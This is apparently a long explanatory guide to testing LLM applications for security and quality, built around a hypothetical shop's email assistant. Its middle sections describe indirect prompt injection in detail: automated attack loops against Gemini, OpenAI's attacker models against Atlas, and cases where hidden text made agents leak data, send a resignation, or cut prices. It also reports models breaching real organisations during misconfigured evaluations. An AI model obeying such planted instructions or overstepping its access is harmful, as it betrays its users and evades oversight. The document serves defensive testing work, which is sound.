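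The shop's assistant has the trifecta too, because it can look up orders, read emails from strangers and send replies. After the audit, the developers restricted the third part, so that order details go only to the address on the order. If the auditors had objected to the first two parts instead, one remedy would have been to have one model read the email and pass on only an order number and a type of request from a fixed list, while ordinary code looked up the order and filled in a standard reply. This would have meant redrawing a diagram at the design stage, but two weeks before launch it would have meant rewriting the email handling, giving up personal replies and repeating most of the tests. A manager might well have accepted the risk instead, leaving the flaw in place.

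### Does late repair really cost many times more?

People who argue for early testing often claim that a defect costs 10 or 100 times more to repair late in a project than at the start. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported it in 1976 and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier decisions, so changing one sentence in the requirements may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and the user manual.

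In Boehm's book, data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies showed the cost of fixing an error rising about a hundredfold before delivery. His data for small projects showed a much flatter curve, which people who repeat the claim tend to leave out.

Much of the other evidence is thin. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources that used data from real projects, and they usually couldn't obtain the data to check it. They also examined a later paper's table of nine supposed studies of the effect. Only one, Boehm's book, used real project data. The others included invented examples and figures with no stated source.

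The most popular version is a chart that people attribute to the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. According to the newsletter Computer Things, Laurent Bossavit searched exhaustively for the study behind it and found that there wasn't one. *Diseased disciplines* describes another chart that writers have misquoted so badly that they changed its meaning. The chart's author had admitted in an earlier article that the study behind it hadn't recorded repair times accurately and used averages from other studies instead.

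Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when they introduced each defect, when they removed it and how long the work took. The table gives the median number of minutes per defect.

| Where developers introduced the defect | Removed in the first review of that work | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 24 |
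| Design | 11 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 13 |

These increases are far less than a hundredfold, and the researchers' statistical test could not distinguish them from chance. Only defects from the planning stage showed a clear increase, from a median of 8 minutes when developers found them in requirements review to 24 minutes when they found them in tests of single components.

The study is good evidence against a universal law, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless. Repair times varied so much that a real doubling could have gone unnoticed. Most of the projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. All of them used the Team Software Process, which includes frequent reviews. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed that process.

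The data also stop at delivery, when the largest increases might begin. At workshops that Menzies and colleagues cite, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times more, respectively, to repair after delivery than early on, but they didn't provide the underlying figures. The study didn't account for how serious each defect was, and about a quarter of the repairs were corrections to comments and messages. Its typical repair time of 13 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to separate customers' emails from their orders.

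Early testing has its own costs. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a post for the programmers' association ACCU, objects that the claim of rising fixing costs ignores the cost of finding mistakes. People who won't read a requirements document may be happy to try a running program, and some mistakes appear only when developers put the parts together. This applies strongly to LLM applications, because nobody can tell from a diagram how often a model will follow instructions in a hostile email.

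Boehm's figures and the 171 projects predate LLM applications, so they cannot establish how expensive late repairs to such applications are. Cobalt's data on penetration tests show how many findings customers repaired and how long those repairs took, but not how much work each one involved.

The two cases above suggest that how hard a flaw is to fix depends more on its type than on when it is found. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours because it still had the previous one. Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak, and it had no earlier version of Copilot known to be safe. Elapsed time doesn't measure effort, though, and two cases can't establish a rule. At the shop, if a new system prompt makes the assistant rude, a developer can restore the old one in minutes, even a year after release. But if the flaw is that the assistant was designed from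 the start to read strangers' emails and customers' orders together, there is no safe version to restore.

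## What does continuous testing add, and what does it miss?

Continuous testing can catch faults that enter an application after its audit, such as an over-generous help article or a new tool without a refund limit. It catches them only if the change triggers a test run and the tests cover the behaviour that went wrong. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described programmes that continually attack their own models. The models became harder to manipulate, but some attacks still succeed. Anthropic has described two periods in which users noticed a decline in quality that its evaluations had missed.

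### What should trigger a run

Running every test after every change would be slow and expensive, so developers need to match the tests to what a change could affect.

| Trigger | Tests to run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded system prompt | The ordinary evaluation suite and all saved attacks | New wording can alter any behaviour |
| New model version | The same, plus newly generated attacks and a fresh check of the grader | Different attacks may work, and the grader may misread a new style of reply |
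| New or changed tool | Conventional tests of its code, access tests, and attacks written for that tool | Saved attacks don't mention a new tool |
| New or edited document | Questions that the document should answer, and a search for hidden instructions | The document can change answers or carry an injection |
| Newly published attack | A reproduction of the attack, with variants | The application is the same, but attackers know more |
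| The calendar | Saved tests through the live connection to the model, new attacks, and a scan for outdated components | The supplier may have changed the model without notice |

Some of these changes happen outside the code. The shop's marketing staff edit help articles in a separate system, so that system has to start the tests when someone saves an article. A new tool also needs new tests. None of the shop's saved attack tests covers requests for store credit, so all of them would still pass after a developer added the loyalty tool. The pipeline could block any change that adds a tool without adding tests for it.

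How often to run the scheduled tests depends on how much damage a fault could do between runs. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 emails a day and its supplier changes the model at a random moment. On average, the assistant would handle about 7,000 emails before the next run if the tests are weekly, and about 1,000 if they are daily.

### Staged release and live monitoring

Even a version that passes its tests can fail on real emails, so the shop can release it in stages. First, it runs the new version on copies of incoming emails, with tools that record each request but pay no refunds. Then it lets the new version answer 5% of customers, or 100 emails a day. Engineers call this group a canary.

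If the new version mishandles 1% of emails, there is a 95% chance that at least one failure will occur during three days with the canary group. About three customers get a bad answer in that time, compared with 60 if the shop had switched everyone at once. A soak period, which is a wait at one stage before expanding the rollout, also exposes faults that take time to develop, such as those in email threads that customers resume after a week.

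A staged release is a weaker test of security, because a fraudster may not write to the shop during those three days. The shop also learns only about what it measures, as OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o showed.

After the full release, code can monitor the daily total of refunds, the number of rejected tool calls and the share of emails that the assistant passes to staff. People also need to read a random sample of conversations, because complaints give a biased picture of the assistant's errors. A customer who receives a wrong answer may write again, but one who receives an undeserved refund has little reason to complain.

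When the shop finds a live failure, a developer replaces the customer's details with invented ones and adds the case to the evaluation suite. She has to preserve whatever caused the failure, such as two people sharing an email address. Adding ordinary emails, such as those about late parcels during a courier strike, keeps the suite close to what customers currently write.

### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

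Google DeepMind's programme is the better documented of the two. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks that the company has run on successive versions of its Gemini model since early 2024. People found the first successful injections by hand, but couldn't keep up with new versions or the variation between runs.

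In the published tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation, and an attacker has hidden instructions in it. Earlier in the conversation, the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if Gemini uses a tool to send the number to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so one hidden text has to work in many different conversations. The loop runs as follows:

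1. The researchers choose the private information, the tool and the format of the hidden text. They generate 2,000 invented conversations and set some aside for the final test.
2. Attack software writes a hidden text, tries it in a batch of the other conversations, and revises it according to the results.
3. The researchers test the best texts on the conversations they set aside. Code checks whether Gemini made the exact tool call with the correct number.
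4. A model uses the successful texts as examples and writes thousands more in different styles.
5. For each successful attack, the researchers produce a response that completes the user's task and ignores the hidden instructions. They train the next version of Gemini on these examples.
6. They attack the new version again, letting the software adapt to it.

The researchers used three search methods. Tree of Attacks with Pruning needs only the target's output. Actor-Critic has one model write attacks and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that the target will make the harmful call. Beam Search adds random tokens to the hidden text and keeps those that raise this probability.

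The table gives the success rates for stealing a passport number. Gemini 2.5 had been trained on attacks that used the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

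Shi and colleagues report an average reduction in attack success of about 47%, which their table shows is in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, and against the calendar tool the best method still succeeded nearly every time. The two versions also differed in general ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

The researchers say the training didn't noticeably harm Gemini's ordinary performance, citing its high score on a public leaderboard. They also found that more capable models weren't necessarily safer, and that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. The shop therefore shouldn't assume that an upgrade from its supplier improves security.

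The researchers placed a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information. In the worst case, this helped more than the training did. With the warning, the best attack on the calendar tool succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5.

The researchers caution that the warning may be overfitted to their simple scenarios, in which the attacker needs only one tool call. The warning could also stop users from sharing information with people they trust. Nasr and colleagues found that a different reminder barely slowed an adaptive search. The shop can try such a warning, but it still needs limits in its tools' code.

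The figures are for Gemini without the filters and other safeguards in Google's products, so they overstate the risk to users. But the researchers used the same search methods to train the model and to test it, and they say they can't measure how well the training protects against unknown kinds of attack.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI runs a similar programme for Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed.

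1. The attacker model writes a hostile text for the agent to encounter, for example in an email.
2. A simulator shows how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model revises the text and tries again, several times, before settling on a final attack.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to resist attacks that still work.
5. Staff use the records to improve monitoring, instructions and other safeguards around the model.
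6. When OpenAI observes outsiders using a new technique, it feeds that technique into the same loop.

In one example, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that the attacker model could lead an agent through tens or hundreds of steps and found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. A new class of attacks prompted the December 2025 update to Atlas. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

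OpenAI's later *GPT‑Red* (2026), which does report measurements, describes an attacker model that trained alongside a group of defending models. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6. *GPT‑Red* doesn't mention Atlas, but the methods are similar enough to suggest that the earlier programme led to this one.

One type of attack imitates the model's own reasoning to make an instruction look like a conclusion the model has already reached. Its success rate reached more than 95% against GPT-5.1 but is below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. However, GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red finished training before it was tested against GPT-5.6, so an attacker trained against the new model might do better. Even at a 0.05% failure rate,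 an attacker making about 1,400 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of a published set of indirect injection scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers did in 13%. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts or how much time each side had, and differences in either could explain much of the gap.

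A small trial on a complete application is more relevant to the shop. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, first in simulation and then for real. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. The shop could develop attacks on a copy of its assistant, but it shouldn't try them on real customers' orders.

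OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved, and outsiders have since found more ways to attack Atlas. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes an attack in which researchers at the security company Zenity asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the page got the agent to message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. The researchers mixed their own instructions with the user's real request and told the agent that it was in a test with invented users. They also exploited filters that recognised threats only in English.

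Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026. Zenity may have attacked a version of Atlas from before the December update, so the case doesn't prove that the update failed. Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the browser tools it tested, and OpenAI says it has strengthened the protections since.

### What an application developer can copy

The shop can't retrain the model it rents or see the probabilities that guide Actor-Critic and Beam Search. It also couldn't afford an attacker model like GPT-Red, whose training Wallace (2026) calls the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

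But the shop can use Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which was usually the most effective method against Gemini and needs only the target's responses. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 developing an attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Like them, the shop can test an attack in conversations that weren't used to develop it.

A programme at Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs, is closer to what an application developer needs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company handles a new attack, whether it comes from staff, automated tools, paid outside researchers or public reports. Staff reproduce the attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, classify it and assign it to someone. A model then writes variants of the attack, and the team keeps some of them out of training to test its defences later.

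The team can quickly change a setting, for example to block a link or a sequence of tool calls, while it retrains defences that take longer to update, such as classifiers. It then simulates the attacks on complete applications with and without a particular defence, to see whether that defence helps or whether another one was already stopping the attacks.

The shop could do all this on a small scale. When someone publishes an attack that hides instructions in attachments, a developer could write a version that asks for a refund, have a model produce 20 variants and keep five for later. She could block attachments that day and spend the next week on a better solution. Gavish reports that the new process produced 75% more artificial test data, but gives no attack success rates, so it's unclear whether the extra data improved protection.

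### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

Both programmes look for attacks. Continuous testing also has to catch ordinary declines in quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults got past the company's checks. The faults were in the systems that run the model, and the model itself had not changed.

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16%.
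- From August 25, an error occasionally made models produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- A change released at about the same time exposed a fault in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips. The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from the options.

Anthropic ran standard evaluations, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to canary groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

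Some invented numbers show how a large fault can disappear in that noise. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 500 test questions right, and sending a request to the wrong server lowers its chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. Average accuracy drops by 0.16 points if 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, and by 3.2 points if 16% do. But two runs of this test can differ by five points through chance alone. Customers whose requests keep going to the wrong server would notice a much larger drop than the average, and Anthropic's routing did tend to send follow-up requests to the same server.

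The third fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on. An earlier workaround had hidden it, much as the shop's old system prompt had hidden a flaw in its order lookup. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine. The shop will have the same problem if it deletes customers' emails quickly, so it should decide in advance which technical details it can keep after deleting them.

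Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Faults can also depend on which cloud service carries the requests. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's. A shop that tested through one service and answered customers through another could have missed the fault. Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters, which takes little computing power, so the shop could run it on every reply.

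A second set of faults followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its coding assistant and related products:

| Change | What tests showed beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| On March 4, Claude Code's default setting gave the model less time to reason | Slightly worse results, with much shorter waits | Users preferred better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 |
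| On March 26, software began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff revealed no problem | A bug kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, until Anthropic repaired it on April 10 |
| On April 16, the system prompt gained limits on the length of replies | Several weeks of tests showed no decline | A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in one test, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20 |

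Better tests would not have helped in the first case, because the tests had already shown the loss and the company misjudged how much users would mind it. In the second, the tests missed an unusual condition, and two unrelated internal differences hid the bug from staff. In the third, the evaluation suite was too narrow. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the test that showed the 3% drop, and with many evaluations, one may fall that much by chance. Removing the limits was still sensible, since it had little downside.

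InfoQ (2026) emphasises that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of the product from those its customers used. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version. It also plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the system prompt changes, test the effect of individual lines in the prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

Customers can also keep their own evidence. InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found a shift in Claude Code's behaviour. If the shop keeps records of its assistant's tool calls, it can look for such a shift without waiting for its supplier to confirm one.

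### How a test suite loses its value

Developers can fit an application to its tests without making it safer. Suppose one saved attack is a question about where Ben's parcel will arrive. To block it, a developer adds an instruction to the system prompt not to discuss other people's parcels. The test now passes, but the assistant may still reveal Ben's address when someone asks about his repair.

The same thing can happen by luck. If a developer tries 20 equally good prompts, each with a true pass rate of 90%, on 100 tests, the best will probably score about 95%. She will choose that one and think she has improved the assistant. To detect this, the shop can keep a quarter of its tests away from the developers and run them only before a release. If the assistant passes 99% of the familiar tests and 90% of the hidden ones, the developers have probably fitted it to the familiar ones. But a hidden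 test becomes a little less useful each time the developers adjust the assistant in response to it, so the shop needs to replace the hidden set from time to time.

Attack sets also go out of date. Shi and colleagues had 1,799 test cases with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against that version, but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new version's robustness without new adaptive attacks. The old set covered different tools from the table above, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the best attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, which shows how misleading the 18% could have been.

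Old attacks are still useful for regression tests. When the researchers tested eight defences with three search methods, attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as older ones in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, the older attacks did better, perhaps because the defence gave the search poor feedback without stopping the attacks themselves. The shop should therefore keep its old attacks and add new ones developed against the current version.

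When one model writes the attacks, answers the emails and grades the replies, testing can also miss errors that affect all three roles. Suppose the model treats couriers as entitled to customers' phone numbers. It is unlikely to write an attack email from a fake courier, because it doesn't classify the request as an attack. If it receives such an email as the assistant, it gives out the number, and as the grader it passes the reply. The results seem to confirm one another, and more runs add to the false confidence.

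Models from three different suppliers would probably share fewer blind spots, but they learned from much of the same public text. Code that searches for an invented phone number could replace the grader here, but it can't supply the missing attack. The shop needs to get that from people, published attacks or failures in live traffic.

### When the gate blocks every change

Suppose the shop's suite has grown to 200 attacks. Running each one ten times gives 2,000 responses for every change. If the assistant handles them all well and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the run produces about 20 false alarms. The chance of no false alarms is 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. A gate that blocks on any flag will therefore block almost every change, and developers will soon learn to override it. For a good version to pass 95% of the time, the grader would have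 to wrongly flag no more than about one response in 39,000.

A threshold on the total number of flags can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss a single attack that starts to work. If the gate blocks at more than 30 flags, a good version fails only about 1% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent. If one attack starts to work in half of its runs, it adds only five flags, so the gate would block that version only about 11% of the time.

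Setting a separate threshold for each attack works better. If the gate blocks a version when any single attack is flagged in three or more of its ten runs, a good version fails about 2% of the time, and the gate catches about 95% of attacks that work half the time. An attack that works one time in 20 would still nearly always pass, so severe risks need more runs or code-based checks.

These calculations fail if the grader always misreads the assistant's reply to a particular attack, because that attack then gets ten flags every time. Comparing the new version with the previous one helps, since the same false alarms appear in both. But with about 20 false alarms in each run, the two totals could easily differ by ten flags by chance. The comparison can also miss a slow decline. If the gate allows each release five more flags than the last, ten releases could add 50. The shop should therefore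 also compare each version with one fixed release whose results people have checked.

Tiered suites reduce cost and false alarms. If one response and its grading cost €0.02 (an invented price), the full suite costs €40 per run, or €600 a week for 15 changes. The shop could instead run 20 attacks on its worst risks ten times after each change, grade them with code, and keep the full suite for two releases a week. This would cost at most €140 a week. At one minute per flag, people would spend about 40 minutes a week on false alarms instead of five hours. However, developers may discover some faults a few days later, after they have built other work on top of them, though still before customers see them.

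A third tier, perhaps monthly and after every model change, could run adaptive searches and have people label a new sample of responses. These tests cost more and their results are harder to compare between runs, so they are better suited to finding new attacks for the suite than to deciding whether to approve a small change.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

Frequent automated attack tests can cause harm. A scheduled run may start overnight, when nobody is there to notice that the test version can issue real refunds. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. Such incidents are why developers need to block outside connections technically rather than rely on a model to follow its instructions.

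The shop's test version should have no password for the payment company and no way to send email outside the test system, because even an invented customer's email address may belong to a real person. Before each run, the testing tool can try a harmless connection that the network should block, and stop the run if it succeeds.

Tests on the isolated copy could miss faults like Anthropic's in 2025, which only tests on live systems could reliably catch. The shop can run all its attacks on the isolated copy and also send ordinary questions to the live assistant from an invented customer whose account has refunds disabled.

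## What do laws and standards require, of whom and when?

The shop, which is in the European Union, has a duty to test its support assistant under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, because the assistant handles customers' names and addresses. As of December 2026, no AI law requires the shop to attack its own assistant or hire auditors. The AI laws that require testing apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to companies that train the most capable models.

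Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with measures that suit the risk. Where appropriate, these include a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. The article sets no interval and doesn't require an outside tester. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, confirms that the Act leaves this duty in place. If a forged email made the assistant reveal Anna's address, a data protection authority could ask the shop when it last tested its order lookup.

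The table sorts the main binding rules by who has to act, when, and whether the tester must be independent. Card companies impose the payment card standard by contract.

| Rule | Who must act | When | Independent tester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | Regularly | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | During development and before release, with monitoring afterwards | Usually not required; exceptions include some biometric systems and regulated products |
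| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | No fixed interval | Not required by the Act itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million | Every year from 2028 | Required |
| Payment card standard (PCI DSS) | Businesses that handle card data | At least every 12 months and after significant changes | Required, but may be an employee |

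### Is the support assistant high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* names the main areas in the annex: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and justice. Most AI systems are in neither group and fall into the Act's minimal-risk tier.

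Answering emails about broken kettles isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a system whose intended purpose matches no listed use can't be high-risk on that basis. This reading comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which aren't binding, but it follows closely from the wording of the Act. The assistant isn't a safety component of a product either, because the July amendment excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or convenience.

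The assistant is therefore not high-risk. The rule that a person must approve refunds above €100 doesn't affect this, because under the draft guidelines human involvement doesn't change a system's classification. A new purpose could change the classification. If the shop began to sell on credit and had the assistant judge whether customers could repay, the same model with the same tools would become part of a high-risk system. Software that inferred callers' anger from their voices on a new phone line would also be high-risk. Detecting anger in an email would not count as emotion recognition, because the Act's definition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face.

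The Act does require the shop to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It doesn't require any particular test, but the developers can easily add a search for the notice to their evaluation suite.

### What a high-risk assistant would need

If the shop goes ahead with credit checks, it is the system's provider under the Act, because it developed the assistant and uses it under its own name. The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates apply even if the standards aren't finished, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

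Under Article 9, the European Union requires providers to test high-risk systems before release and, as appropriate, at any time during development. Providers must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. Such thresholds suit an application whose responses vary. The shop could decide in advance that its tests must show, with 95% confidence, that the assistant reveals another customer's finances in fewer than 1% of attack runs.

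However, the shop would set the 1% itself, because the Act requires metrics and thresholds appropriate to the system's purpose but gives no numbers.

Article 9 also seems to conflict with Article 2, which exempts testing and development before a system reaches the market. The two are consistent if the duty to test must be met by release. The shop can build an untested prototype without breaking the Act, but it can't put the assistant into service until it has done the tests.

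Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must guard, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection seems to fit that description, though the article doesn't name it. Nor does the article prescribe a penetration test or any other method. Since July, a system covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets that act's essential cybersecurity requirements and certain formal conditions.

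Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the requirements. Providers assess their own systems for most listed uses, including credit checks, and official outside assessors, called notified bodies, currently handle only the biometric systems among those uses. For regulated products, the product's own legislation determines whether an outside assessor is needed. The July amendment makes clear that a manufacturer doesn't have to bring in a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

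The shop's developers could therefore build the credit check, attack it, grade the results and declare that it complies without anyone outside the company examining it first. Authorities can investigate later, once customers have started to use the system.

After release, Article 72, the European Union's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Logs and complaints could supply much of this data. The article doesn't require providers to repeat their attack tests at any interval. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the duties of providers of listed systems begin.

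### Does a new model count as a substantial modification?

Article 43 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

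The shop's present assistant isn't high-risk, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The shop can replace the model without a new assessment under the AI Act, but the GDPR still requires it to test its security measures.

The answer would probably be different for the version with credit checks. The purpose stays the same when the shop switches models, so the answer depends on whether the change affects compliance. In a recital, which explains the Act's articles, the European Union (2024) includes a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that can make a system count as new. A new model seems at least as significant. It may reject creditworthy customers more often or follow injected instructions more readily, and the shop would have to repeat its tests to rule this out.

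A small edit could also qualify. In one of the shop's earlier tests, a reworded system prompt led the assistant to send Ben's address to Anna. The definition is based on the effect of a change, so the number of altered lines is a poor guide to whether the shop needs a new assessment.

The shop could avoid some of this by naming, in its first assessment, the models it may switch to and the tests that a replacement must pass. The definition leaves out changes that the provider foresaw, and Article 43 explicitly exempts changes to systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined those changes in advance. The level of detail that such a plan needs is less clear. "Any model that passes our tests" may be too vague, since it describes almost every replacement.

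An update by the model's supplier is harder to classify. The definition refers to a change to the system, whoever makes it, so an unannounced update might count even though the shop did nothing. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The shop should use that agreement to get notice of every model change.

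A company might also turn someone else's ordinary chatbot into a high-risk system. That company then becomes the provider, and under the July amendment the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly ruled out such use.

Systems already in use get a long exemption. If the shop introduced its credit check before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only after a significant change to the design, which the Act treats as essentially the same as a substantial modification. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

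This gives companies a reason to keep outdated models. They can stay outside the rules by doing so, but may have to go through the whole procedure if they switch to a model that resists attacks better.

### Companies that train the most capable models

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the shop rents. Article 55 covers those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act allows internal testing. Under a voluntary code of practice, providers should also use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, for instance when they have looked for qualified ones and found none.

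According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires providers to allocate four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Treating ownership and assurance as separate responsibilities makes it less likely that a risk's owners will be the only people who check it.

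None of this makes the shop a model provider. Fine-tuning the model on old emails wouldn't either, because under the Commission's 2025 guidelines a company that modifies a model usually becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The supplier's tests don't replace the shop's own, because the supplier has never seen the refund tool.

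In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring independent review of AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, as the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) contrasts it with the earlier two, which rely mainly on developers' own documents and reports.

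The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to commission an annual independent audit starts a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), that duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the preceding year, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. A large retailer that rents its model wouldn't have this duty, whatever its revenue, because it isn't a frontier developer.

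LegiScan's summary of *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what a large developer's safety framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and third-party evaluations. It also mentions reports before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Audits take place on a fixed schedule instead. They are audits in the strict sense rather than attacks by a security team, and an auditor could presumably check compliance by reading records and interviewing staff.

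The 2025 text of California's bill AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol in a state register and would let people report misconduct by those enrolled. It wouldn't require the shop, or any other company that builds applications, to commission an audit.

### Voluntary guidance

Official bodies and professional groups have published more specific advice for companies outside these laws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued two profiles in July 2024, one on the risks of generative AI and one on developing AI software securely. OWASP issued a guide to red teaming generative AI and a broader AI testing guide in 2025. The UK government published its code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025.

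| Guidance | When to test | Who should test |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Before and after release | For structured feedback exercises, people not directly involved in developing the same model |
| NIST's secure-development profile | During development, with automated regression tests where possible | No independent tester required |
| OWASP's red teaming guide | Repeatedly, from the model alone to the running system | A team with a mix of skills |
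| OWASP's AI testing guide | Throughout the system's life | No particular tester |
| UK code of practice | Before release, and again after a major update | Preferably independent security testers |

NIST's secure-development profile comes closest to covering developers' automated testing. It recommends that software tests cover AI models, and it lists penetration testing and red teaming alongside tests of single components. It asks for independence at a different point, when the design is reviewed against the security requirements. The reviewer should be an automated process or someone who wasn't involved in the design. The shop could meet this recommendation by having a developer from another project review the plan for the refund tool.

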